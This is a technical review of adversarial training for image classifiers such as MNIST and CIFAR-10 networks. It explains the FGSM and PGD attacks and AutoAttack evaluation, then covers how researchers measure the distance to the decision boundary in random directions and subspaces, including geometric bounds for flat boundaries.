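# Adversarial training and the distance to the decision boundary in random directions around benign examples

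## What are decision boundaries, adversarial examples and adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method of making an image classifier resistant to small changes designed to cause errors. During training, an attack algorithm searches for such changes, and the network learns to classify the changed images correctly. But the algorithm follows only one path away from each image, and an image can change in a vast number of other ways. Whether the protection extends to those other changes depends on how far one can move from an ordinary image in those directions before the network's prediction changes.

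### Images as points in a space

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test dataset, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 values. Each colour photograph in CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cat, truck and ship, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. If each value has its own axis, running from 0 for dark to 1 for full brightness, an image is a single point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and editing the image moves that point.

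A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. It does this for every possible input, including the overwhelming majority that look like static to a person, so it divides the input space into regions, one or more per class. The decision boundary is the surface where these regions meet and the predicted class changes. The regions are far larger than the sets of images that people would recognise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the points a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class spread over ten or twenty. They suggest that this is why no image is far from the region of a wrong class.

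A benign example is an unperturbed input, usually a test image that the network classifies correctly. A direction is a vector $u$ of length 1, which sets how much each pixel value changes relative to the others. Moving a distance $t$ from the benign example $x$ in this direction gives $x + tu$, and the distance to the boundary is the smallest $t$ at which the predicted class changes. The worst-case distance is the smallest such distance over all directions, and the random-direction distance is the distance along a randomly drawn $u$.

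### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures of distance recur in this literature. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The RMS (root mean square) distance is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which makes distances comparable across images of different sizes.

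A perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change open to the attacker in a stated norm, that is, a stated measure of distance. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight levels. If all 3,072 values shift by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is

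$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.4\times 0.0314\approx 1.74,$$

and its RMS length is still 8/255, or about 0.031. If only one value shifts by eight levels, the L-infinity distance is the same as before but the L2 length is only 0.031. The set of all points within the L-infinity budget, known as the L-infinity ball, is therefore a cube in 3,072 dimensions, whose corners lie about 55 times as far from the centre as the middles of its faces.

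The size of a budget means little unless the norm is given. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard of defences, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, that budget changes each value by only about 2.3 levels, compared with the 8 levels allowed by an L-infinity budget of 8/255. On MNIST, where researchers often use an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the corners of the cube of allowed perturbations lie at an L2 distance of 8.4 from the original image.

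An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example for a benign example of class $c$ as a point within the budget that is a valid image, with values between 0 and 1, and that the classifier assigns to a class other than $c$. Adversarial examples exist around an image exactly when the decision boundary cuts through the ball of points within the budget.

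### How an attack finds one: FGSM and PGD

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. Suppose a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$. An attacker who adds $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each one with a negative weight raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with $n$, even though no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

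Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), has three steps. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each one. Last, the attacker discards the sizes in this gradient, keeps the signs, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

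$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the true label and $L$ for the loss. If every component of the gradient is non-zero, the result is a corner of the cube. This is the most damaging corner for a linear two-class model and an approximation, often a good enough one, for a deep network. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

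The gradient at the benign example describes the loss only close to that point, and the loss may bend before a full-size step is complete. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball. It moves every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit, and the cycle repeats. For training on CIFAR-10, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses seven steps of two levels each, with $\varepsilon$ set to eight. Seven steps could move a value 14 levels without the projection,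 so the attack can reach the surface of the ball and then move along it to a point with higher loss.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples computed against that same network. In the first practical version, Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the loss to benign images and half to FGSM versions of them, which they kept recomputing against the current network. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained control networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. Their explanation was that random noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so most noisy images are no harder to classify than the originals. Training on random directions thus gave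 almost no protection in the direction of the attack. This report asks the reverse question, whether training on adversarial examples changes the distance to the decision boundary in random directions.

Mądry and colleagues put the idea into the form that the field still uses, a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

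For an image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss that any perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ (usually the L-infinity ball) can produce. The expectation averages this worst loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimization chooses the parameters that make the average as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two problems. PGD produces one attacked version of each image in a small batch while the parameters are held fixed, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on these images. For the next batch, PGD attacks the updated network.

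In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an adversarial training iteration with the common ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. One-step attacks take far less, but training on them can cause robustness to collapse suddenly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), this happened even with a strong one-step method, in about half the runs without a safeguard.

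Adversarial training is also harder for the network than ordinary training, because it has to separate whole cubes around the points rather than just the points, which requires a more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks under PGD training ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks learned well from benign images alone.

### How well it works

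The standard measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the perturbation budget. This is only an upper bound on the ideal measure, the share of inputs with no adversarial example within that budget, because a better attack might succeed where earlier ones failed. Computing the ideal measure exactly is intractable for networks of useful size.

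The bound can be far from the true value. Croce and Hein examined a defended CIFAR-10 network whose loss gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. They then divided the network's scores by a constant, and PGD began to find adversarial examples. This division doesn't change any prediction or move the decision boundary. The network is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence disrupts the gradients that attacks use but hardly moves the boundary.

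Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth uses no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. It has been the usual test of robustness since, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, decline to treat it or PGD as ground truth, because robust accuracy depends on the choice of attack, norm and settings.

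The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard of RobustBench, which scores networks with AutoAttack, is 73.71% for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The same network has a clean accuracy (accuracy on benign test images) of 93.68%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images. It dates from 2024 and was still in first place when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* appeared in June 2026. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy for a network that is not on the leaderboard.

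A network with ordinary training scores 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust on the same leaderboard, and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* reaches 99.5% clean. The best robust scores now exceed the 44.04% of the network by Mądry and colleagues and the 66.56% of the 2021 leader. These scores are provisional because a new attack can lower them. The second-placed entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its score to 73.10%.

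Robust accuracy has a natural ceiling below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and people scored about the same on the attacked images in a small study. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted.

### One attacked point in a ball full of directions

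In principle, the min-max objective covers every direction inside the cube, because if the worst point has a low loss, so does every other point. But PGD only approximates the worst point, and the network trains on a single attacked version of an image each time that image comes up. In the recipe of Mądry and colleagues, the attack picks a new random start each time, so a few hundred passes through the data yield a few hundred points per image. In the scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, nearly every synthetic image appeared only once. The cube around a CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3072}$ corners, a number with more than 900 digits, and infinitely many directions between them. The objective places no constraint on the boundary outside the cube.

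Adversarial training may move the decision boundary away from a benign example in all directions, including those the attack never searched. Alternatively, it may move the boundary away only in the directions the attack searched, and leave it in place or even bring it closer in others. Networks with either outcome could have the same robust accuracy against the attack used in training.

Mądry and colleagues found some evidence for the more favourable outcome, at least inside the ball. They took five images from each dataset, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points lay far apart, at close to right angles to one another as seen from the image. However, all of these searches followed gradients, and Mądry and colleagues accepted that they might have missed isolated points with a much higher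 loss. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) examines the boundary without following gradients, by measuring the distance to it in many random directions.

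## How is the neighbourhood of an image sampled in many directions?

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, began with a defence called region classification, which classifies random points in a small cube around the input (100 in their tests) and returns the majority label. This corrects many adversarial examples, because an attack that seeks the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where most of the surrounding points still get the right label. He and colleagues then designed an attack that goes further past the boundary, until the network misclassifies both the image and 19 randomly shifted copies of it. Against this attack, region classification on networks with ordinary training labelled only 1% of MNIST images and 5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The small cube evidently held too little information, so the researchers measured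 the distance to the boundary in many directions and well beyond the cube.

The measurements were meant to help tell adversarial examples from benign ones, but they are also relevant to adversarial training because they were taken on pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture, which was a small convolutional network for MNIST and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. One was trained normally and the other with PGD adversarial training, using the usual L-infinity budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

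### Drawing the directions

A direction is uniformly random if no direction is likelier than any other. To draw one, a researcher takes one number per pixel value from a normal distribution (the bell curve), independently each time, and divides the resulting vector by its length. This works because the joint probability density of the numbers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{-g_i^2/2} = e^{-\lVert g\rVert^2/2},$$

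which depends on the length of the vector $g$ but not on where it points. Numbers from a flat distribution between −1 and 1 would not do. Those vectors would fill a cube, and too many of them would point towards its corners.

He and colleagues used random directions at right angles to one another. One way to get them is to draw vectors as above and subtract from each new vector its components along the earlier ones. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, do this with the QR decomposition, a standard matrix operation that turns a matrix of random columns into one whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. In 3,072 dimensions, two independent draws meet at 90 degrees, give or take about one degree, so each subtraction is small, but together the subtractions remove about a third of the thousandth vector's squared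 length before it is scaled back to length 1.

On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues drew 1,000 directions per image, about a third of the number of dimensions. On MNIST they drew 784, as many as there are dimensions, and followed each one both ways, which makes 1,568 rays. Although the 784 directions span the whole MNIST space, they can all be far from a direction of interest, such as the direction to the nearest boundary point. The squares of that direction's cosines with the 784 axes add up to 1, so a typical cosine is about 1/28, and even the best-aligned axis usually points some 83 degrees away from it.

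### Stepping outward

The search moves away from the image along each ray in equal steps, and the network classifies the point reached after each step. The search stops at the first point where the predicted class differs from the prediction for the original image. He et al. recorded the distance to that point and the new class.

He and colleagues set the step as an RMS distance of 0.02 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 2 on CIFAR-10, where they kept the 0 to 255 scale. The table converts these steps to L2 distances and compares them with the average length of the adversarial changes they found on the same networks. They found those changes with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the prediction.

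| L2 distance, pixel values from 0 to 1 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the search | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Average smallest change found, ordinary training | 2.05 | 0.18 |
| Average smallest change found, PGD training | 2.46 | 0.83 |

The grid is too coarse to resolve worst-case distances. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the nearest boundary is on average less than half a step from the image. A ray pointing straight at it would give a distance of 0.43, more than twice the true figure. On MNIST, the nearest boundary is about four steps away, but the two networks' distances differ by only 0.41, less than one step. The coarseness matters much less in random directions, where the boundary is usually many times farther away.

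Each recorded distance is too long by up to one step, and the search can miss any region of another class that is thinner than a step. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, recommend choosing the step from the network's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast its output can change with distance. The step should be small enough for the output to change almost linearly between neighbouring points. For a network that distinguishes ships from planes, they found that most straight lines between two images crossed the boundary once, but some crossed it several times.

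A finer grid takes longer to search. In the slowest case, benign images on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, He and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for 1,000 directions on a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. At that rate, searching around all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take eight days, or nearly three months with steps a tenth as long. Each search ends at the boundary, so adversarial examples that lie just past it took much less time.

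A binary search needs fewer model evaluations than stepping outward in small increments. It starts from two points on the ray with different predicted classes, tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the class changes, and repeats. Fifteen tests narrow the interval by a factor of more than 30,000. But if the ray crosses the boundary several times, the search may find a later crossing and overstate the distance. Stepping outward until the class changes and then bisecting the last step would locate the first crossing precisely with few extra tests, although it would still miss very thin regions.

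### Summarising the distances

He and colleagues sorted the distances for a single image from shortest to longest and plotted them as a curve, colouring each point by the class on the far side of the boundary. The curve's height is the minimum distance at its left end and the median at its midpoint. If the curve stays near zero for most of its width, the boundary is close to the image in most directions. The curves of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples looked like this, and nearly all their points had the colour of the original class, which is why a majority vote among neighbours corrects such examples well.

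To compare many images, they reduced each curve to its minimum and median, then sorted each statistic across the images, so the same position in the two plots may refer to different images. The median describes a typical random change, since half of the sampled rays meet the boundary before that distance. The minimum is harder to interpret. It can only fall or stay the same as rays are added, so a minimum over 1,568 rays and one over 1,000 are not strictly comparable. Neither minimum estimates the worst-case distance, because the sample almost certainly contains nothing close to the worst direction.

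The recorded classes also give the adjacent-class purity. For the top $k$ classes, this is the share of rays that end in one of the $k$ most frequent neighbouring classes. If 600 of 1,000 rays around a picture of a deer end in the horse region, 250 in the dog region and the rest elsewhere, the top-one purity is 0.60 and the top-two purity is 0.85. With ten classes there are nine possible neighbours, so an even spread would give a top-one purity of 0.11. The top-one purity is near 1 when almost all rays end in the same class, and it falls as the rays spread over more classes.

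He and colleagues trained a small neural network that learned to tell benign examples from those of their own attack, using the sorted distances and the first three purity scores. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, this detector wrongly flagged 3.6% of the benign examples and missed 1.2% of the adversarial ones, although the test set had only 100 examples. On MNIST, no single threshold on the minimum or median distance could separate the two groups, so the shape of the whole curve matters for telling them apart.

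### Noise, slices and random subspaces

An older and simpler method is to add random noise to an image and check whether its label changes. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested three classifiers, using 125 original images and their adversarial versions for each. They added normally distributed noise to each image 100 times at each noise level, with standard deviations from about a sixth to about six times that of the adversarial change. The originals kept their labels far more reliably than the adversarial versions did.

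In thousands of dimensions, such noise has almost the same length every time, so each noise level tests a thin shell around the image. A probe shows only whether the label survives at one radius, while the ray search of He and colleagues measures the distance to the boundary. If every ray crossed the boundary exactly once, the share of probes that keep the label at a given radius would equal the share of directions in which the boundary lies farther out, and probes at many radii would reproduce the sorted-distance curve. In almost every experiment on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, either all 100 probes kept the label or all of them lost it. This is consistent with the distance to the boundary varying little between random directions around the same image.

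The result also depends on the kind of noise. Tabacof and Valle repeated the test with noise of the same variance but more extreme values, sampled from the pixel changes in adversarial examples. On ImageNet, this noise changed labels more often than Gaussian noise did. It concentrates more of the change in a few pixels, so its directions are no longer uniformly distributed.

Two-dimensional slices show the shape of the boundary as well as its distance. A researcher picks two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, has the network classify the points $x + au + bv$ for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$, and colours each point by its predicted class. Distances within the plane stay exact, whereas projecting the whole input space onto a page may put distant points on the same spot. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) used the plane that contains the worst-case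 direction and one random direction. In its slices the boundary was nearly straight, except where the regions of three classes met. However, 3,072 perpendicular axes give about 4.7 million pairs, each with its own plane, so a few slices are weak evidence about the rest, particularly if someone chose them for their looks.

Fawzi and colleagues also searched for adversarial perturbations within random subspaces. They drew $m$ random directions and looked for the shortest combination of them that changes the prediction. With $m = 1$, the subspace is a line, and the result is the random-direction distance, measured in whichever of the line's two directions gives the shorter distance. With $m$ equal to the number of pixel values, the result is the worst-case distance. They ran the search on 1,000 images per network, with a new subspace for each image, and varied $m$ from a hundredth of the dimensions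 to all of them. As $m$ grew, the distance fell steadily towards the worst case.

Godfrey and colleagues instead fixed the budget and counted how often PGD succeeded when its steps were confined to the subspace. They found that some standard step sizes were too small for the attack to reach the edge of the budget, so it was testing a smaller budget than the nominal one. They therefore derived new step sizes, which in the L-infinity case depend on the dimension of the subspace.

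Both of these subspace searches follow gradients, so gradient masking can mislead them. The ray search, the noise probes and the slices need only the predicted class, so masking does not affect them.

### Random directions inside an adversarial subspace

Fawzi and colleagues choose the subspace at random and then look for the worst direction in it. One can also do the reverse, and choose the subspace adversarially but the directions in it at random. The first step is to find several perpendicular directions that all lead to a nearby boundary, as Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) did in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* with a linear approximation of the loss. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, search for the boundary itself. For each image $x$ they look for a change $\delta_1$ that is as short as possible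 and makes the network misclassify the image, then for a change $\delta_2$ at right angles to the first, and so on. At stage $m$ they minimize

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + \kappa\,\lVert\delta_m\rVert$$

under three constraints: the network must misclassify $x+\delta_m$, all pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and $\delta_m$ must be perpendicular to every earlier change. Here $L$ is the loss for the correct class, so the first term shrinks as the network becomes more wrong. The second term penalizes length, and a binary search sets its weight $\kappa$. A general-purpose optimizer solves the problem approximately, so the length of each change is an upper bound on the shortest possible one. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues stopped at 50 directions, a limit they set to contain the cost. On MNIST the optimizer ran out earlier and found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

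These 50 directions are the axes of the subspace, and the boundary could still be farther from the image in directions between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues draw 100 random directions within the subspace. They apply the method for drawing a uniform direction to the axes instead of the pixels, drawing one normally distributed number per axis and summing the axes weighted by these numbers. A binary search then finds the boundary along each direction. They repeat this for subspaces of growing size, from the first few axes to all 50, and divide the longest distance in each subspace by the longest distance along its axes. A ratio of 2 would mean that the boundary somewhere between the axes is twice as far away as it is along the axis where it is farthest.

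They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and two architectures, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5. A hundred directions are enough to estimate an average distance, even in 50 dimensions. In a check on one image, ten independent samples of 100 directions gave mean distances with a standard deviation below 1%. The sample is less reliable for the longest distance, which depends on rare directions.

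"Random direction" thus means something different here than in the experiments of He and colleagues. A random direction inside the adversarial subspace is a mixture of 50 directions that an optimizer chose because the boundary was close. A random direction from the full CIFAR-10 space has, on average, only 1.6% (50/3,072) of its squared length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace. Its cosine with the closest-boundary direction is typically about 0.018, compared with 0.14 for a random direction inside the adversarial subspace. For the same image and network, the boundary can therefore be close in nearly every random direction of the subspace and far away in nearly every random direction of the full space.

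### When a ray leaves the range of valid images

Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, but a ray can extend beyond that range. The background of an MNIST digit is exactly 0, and a random direction lowers about half of the pixel values, so practically every ray leaves the valid range at its first step. CIFAR-10 images have fewer values at the limits, so rays have more room before they leave the range. Even so, at an RMS distance of 8 levels, the one of the 3,072 values that changes most has typically moved by nearly 30.

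The usual remedy for pixel values outside the valid range is clipping, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1 before the network classifies the image. Tabacof and Valle clipped their images and observed little effect on the statistics of their noise. He et al. also clipped, at much greater distances from the original image, and Paiton et al. object that this destroys the right angles between He et al.'s directions. When Paiton et al. recomputed the angles for 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still perpendicular, and most angles were well below 90 degrees.

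For example, when the original image is all black, clipping cancels every decrease in pixel value and keeps every increase, so all rays lean towards brighter images. Two rays that were perpendicular are now about 71 degrees apart, and each perturbation loses about 29% of its length. Opposite rays end up at right angles instead of 180 degrees apart, because they brighten different pixels. The 1,568 rays on MNIST are therefore less varied than the same number of unclipped rays, and the distance along an unclipped ray overstates how far the image has moved. Farther out, the brightened pixels reach 1 and stop changing too. Once they all have, every pixel is black or white, the image is at a corner of the cube of valid images, and further steps have no effect. If the prediction has not changed by then, the ray does not cross a decision boundary.

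The lost length is easy to restore. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to scale up a perturbation $\delta$ by exactly the factor $\eta$ that gives it the intended length after clipping. If pixel value $i$ can move by at most $c_i$ before it reaches its limit, the squared L2 length after clipping is

$$\sum_i \min\big(\eta^2\delta_i^2,\; c_i^2\big).$$

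As $\eta^2$ grows, each term rises linearly until its pixel reaches the limit, then stays constant. Sorting the pixels by the value of $\eta^2$ at which this happens and adding up the terms gives the right $\eta$ without trial and error. This corrects the length of the change but not its direction. For searches within a subspace, Godfrey and colleagues clip the image and then project the change back into the subspace. If the subspace is not aligned with the pixel axes, the projection can push some pixel values out of range again.

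Paiton and colleagues count only the boundary points that are valid images, without clipping. On CIFAR-10 this kept at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, 90% of the boundary points in six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network lay outside the valid range. Even short rays can leave the valid range before they meet a boundary. This happened in 7% of searches when Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed the direction in which a linear approximation put the nearest boundary.

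Discarding these rays leaves the angles unchanged but probably biases the distances. Long rays are more likely to leave the valid range than short ones, so the remaining rays will tend to be too short on average. The size of this bias will differ between networks that lose different shares of their rays. One could instead treat a ray that reaches no boundary within the valid range as infinitely long. The median distance would then still be meaningful whenever more than half of the rays reached a boundary within that range, which was not always the case for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

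## Why is the boundary farther away in random directions than in the worst one?

A neural network's decision boundary can be close to an image in one direction and far away in nearly all others without having an unusual shape. Even a flat boundary has this property in a space with thousands of dimensions. The distances to a flat boundary can be calculated exactly, which gives a baseline for the measurements on real networks.

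### A flat boundary

Suppose that the boundary near a benign example is flat and that its nearest point is at distance $r$. The direction to that point, $n$, is perpendicular to the boundary. A ray at an angle $\theta$ to $n$ gets closer to the boundary by only $\cos\theta$ for each unit it travels, so it meets the boundary at distance

$$t = \frac{r}{\cos\theta}.$$

This is $2r$ at 60 degrees and $57r$ at 89 degrees. At 90 degrees or more, the ray never meets the boundary.

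For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, $\cos\theta$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. If we choose the axes so that $n$ is the first axis, $\cos\theta$ is the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square is $1/d$ on average.

When $d$ is large, the cosine follows a bell curve almost exactly, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is 55.4. Half of all draws from a bell curve lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean, so half of all random lines through the image have a cosine within $0.674/55.4 \approx 0.0122$ of zero, which puts them within 0.7 degrees of parallel to the boundary. If the search follows each line both ways, the median distance is $r/0.0122$, or about $82r$. The mean distance is infinite, because a few lines are so nearly parallel to the boundary that they dominate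 any average.

The shortest ray in a sample is much shorter than the median, but still far longer than $r$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the shortest of 1,000 one-way rays on CIFAR-10 is about $55.4r/3.2 \approx 17r$. Drawing ten times as many rays reduces this only to about $14r$.

| Images | Dimensions $d$ | $\sqrt{d}$ | Median distance, both ways | Shortest of 1,000 one-way rays |
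|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | $42r$ | $9r$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | $82r$ | $17r$ |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | $575r$ | $120r$ |

Half of all rays point away from a flat boundary and never meet it. But a classifier with ten classes can have up to nine boundaries around an image, and a ray stops at the first one it meets. If all nine were flat, equally close and perpendicular to one another, the median one-way distance on CIFAR-10 would be about $38r$, and it would be longer if some were farther away.

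For any complete set of $d$ perpendicular axes, the squared cosines between $n$ and the axes add up to 1, so at least one of them is $1/d$ or more. Along that axis, searched both ways, the boundary is at most $\sqrt{d}\,r$ away, which is $28r$ on MNIST. The shortest of the 784 distances is that long only for the least favourable orientation of the axes, and is usually about $8r$ if the orientation is random.

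The guarantee does not cover He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sample, because all 1,000 of their directions could in principle be perpendicular to $n$. Strictly, it does not cover their MNIST sample either, because of the clipping that Paiton and colleagues object to.

### Random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues extended the argument to the worst direction within a random subspace, which they call the semi-random regime. Inside a subspace, the shortest path to a flat boundary runs along the projection of $n$ onto the subspace. If this projection has length $s$, the path has length $r/s$. Projecting a fixed direction onto a random $m$-dimensional subspace is equivalent to keeping $m$ of the $d$ coordinates of a random direction, so $s^2$ is $m/d$ on average. The nearest boundary point in the subspace is therefore at a distance of about

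$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r.$$

With $m = 1$ this is the square-root law for a single line, and with $m = d$ it is $r$. If $m$ is a hundredth of $d$, the distance is only $10r$. On CIFAR-10, an attacker confined to 31 random dimensions out of 3,072 therefore needs a change ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of He and colleagues, where the average smallest change was 0.18, that would be an L2 length of 1.8, about the same as shifting every pixel value by 8 levels.

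Their theorem also covers boundaries that bend slightly. They define the curvature $\kappa$ of the boundary between two classes by fitting balls against it from both sides. At the point where the boundary bends most tightly, they take the largest ball that touches it without crossing, and $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the radius of that ball. A flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$. Because they apply the definition to each pair of classes separately, the sharp corners where three classes meet do not count. With $r_S$ for the distance in the random subspace, the theorem is

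$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r \;\le\; r_S \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r,$$

on the condition that

$$\kappa_k\, r_k \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

for every other class $k$ whose boundary is not too far away. Here $r_k$ is the distance to the boundary with class $k$, and $\kappa_k$ is the curvature of that boundary. The factors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend only on $m$ and on the chance of failure that one accepts. For a flat boundary, the constants 0.875 and 1.45 drop out.

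The theorem bounds the distance tightly for large subspaces but only loosely for single directions. When $m$ is at least 250, $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ lie between 0.8 and 1.3 at the setting that Fawzi and colleagues plot. At the same setting with $m = 1$, the version for two classes and a flat boundary says that the distance is between 0.31 and 33 times $\sqrt{d}\,r$ with 90% probability. Much of this range reflects real variation between directions, since the bell curve itself gives a 90% range of 0.5 to 16 times $\sqrt{d}\,r$.

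The curvature condition is also far stricter for single directions. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes at the same setting, the theorem requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least about 1,200 times $r$ for a 31-dimensional subspace and about 17 million times $r$ for a single random line. The requirement for a line is so large partly because the theorem has to allow for lines that are nearly parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away.

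Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on one MNIST network, one CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks. For each image, they divided the distance in a random subspace by $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$, which should give a ratio of about 1. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 as $m$ fell from $d$ to $d/100$.

At $m = d/100$, the measurements are close to what a flat boundary would give. On MNIST, where $m$ is only about 8, a flat boundary would give an average ratio of 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.33, and the measured values were 1.05 and 0.34. The measured average was higher than a flat boundary would give on CIFAR-10 (1.10 instead of 1.02) and ImageNet (1.04 instead of almost exactly 1). On these two datasets, the boundary may bend slightly away from the image, or the search may have been slightly less successful in small subspaces.

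They report no such average for a single random direction, only one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that a network labels an artichoke after enough random noise is added. The noise is plainly visible, while the worst change within ten random dimensions is much fainter. Another demonstration used a subspace made up of combinations of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Although the theorem doesn't cover this subspace, because its directions are not uniformly random, a combination too faint to see made the network label a photograph a pineapple.

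### From noise to distance

The flat case also links the worst-case distance to the error rate under random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to estimate how close adversarial examples should be. In their half-space model, the network misclassifies exactly the points on the far side of a flat boundary.

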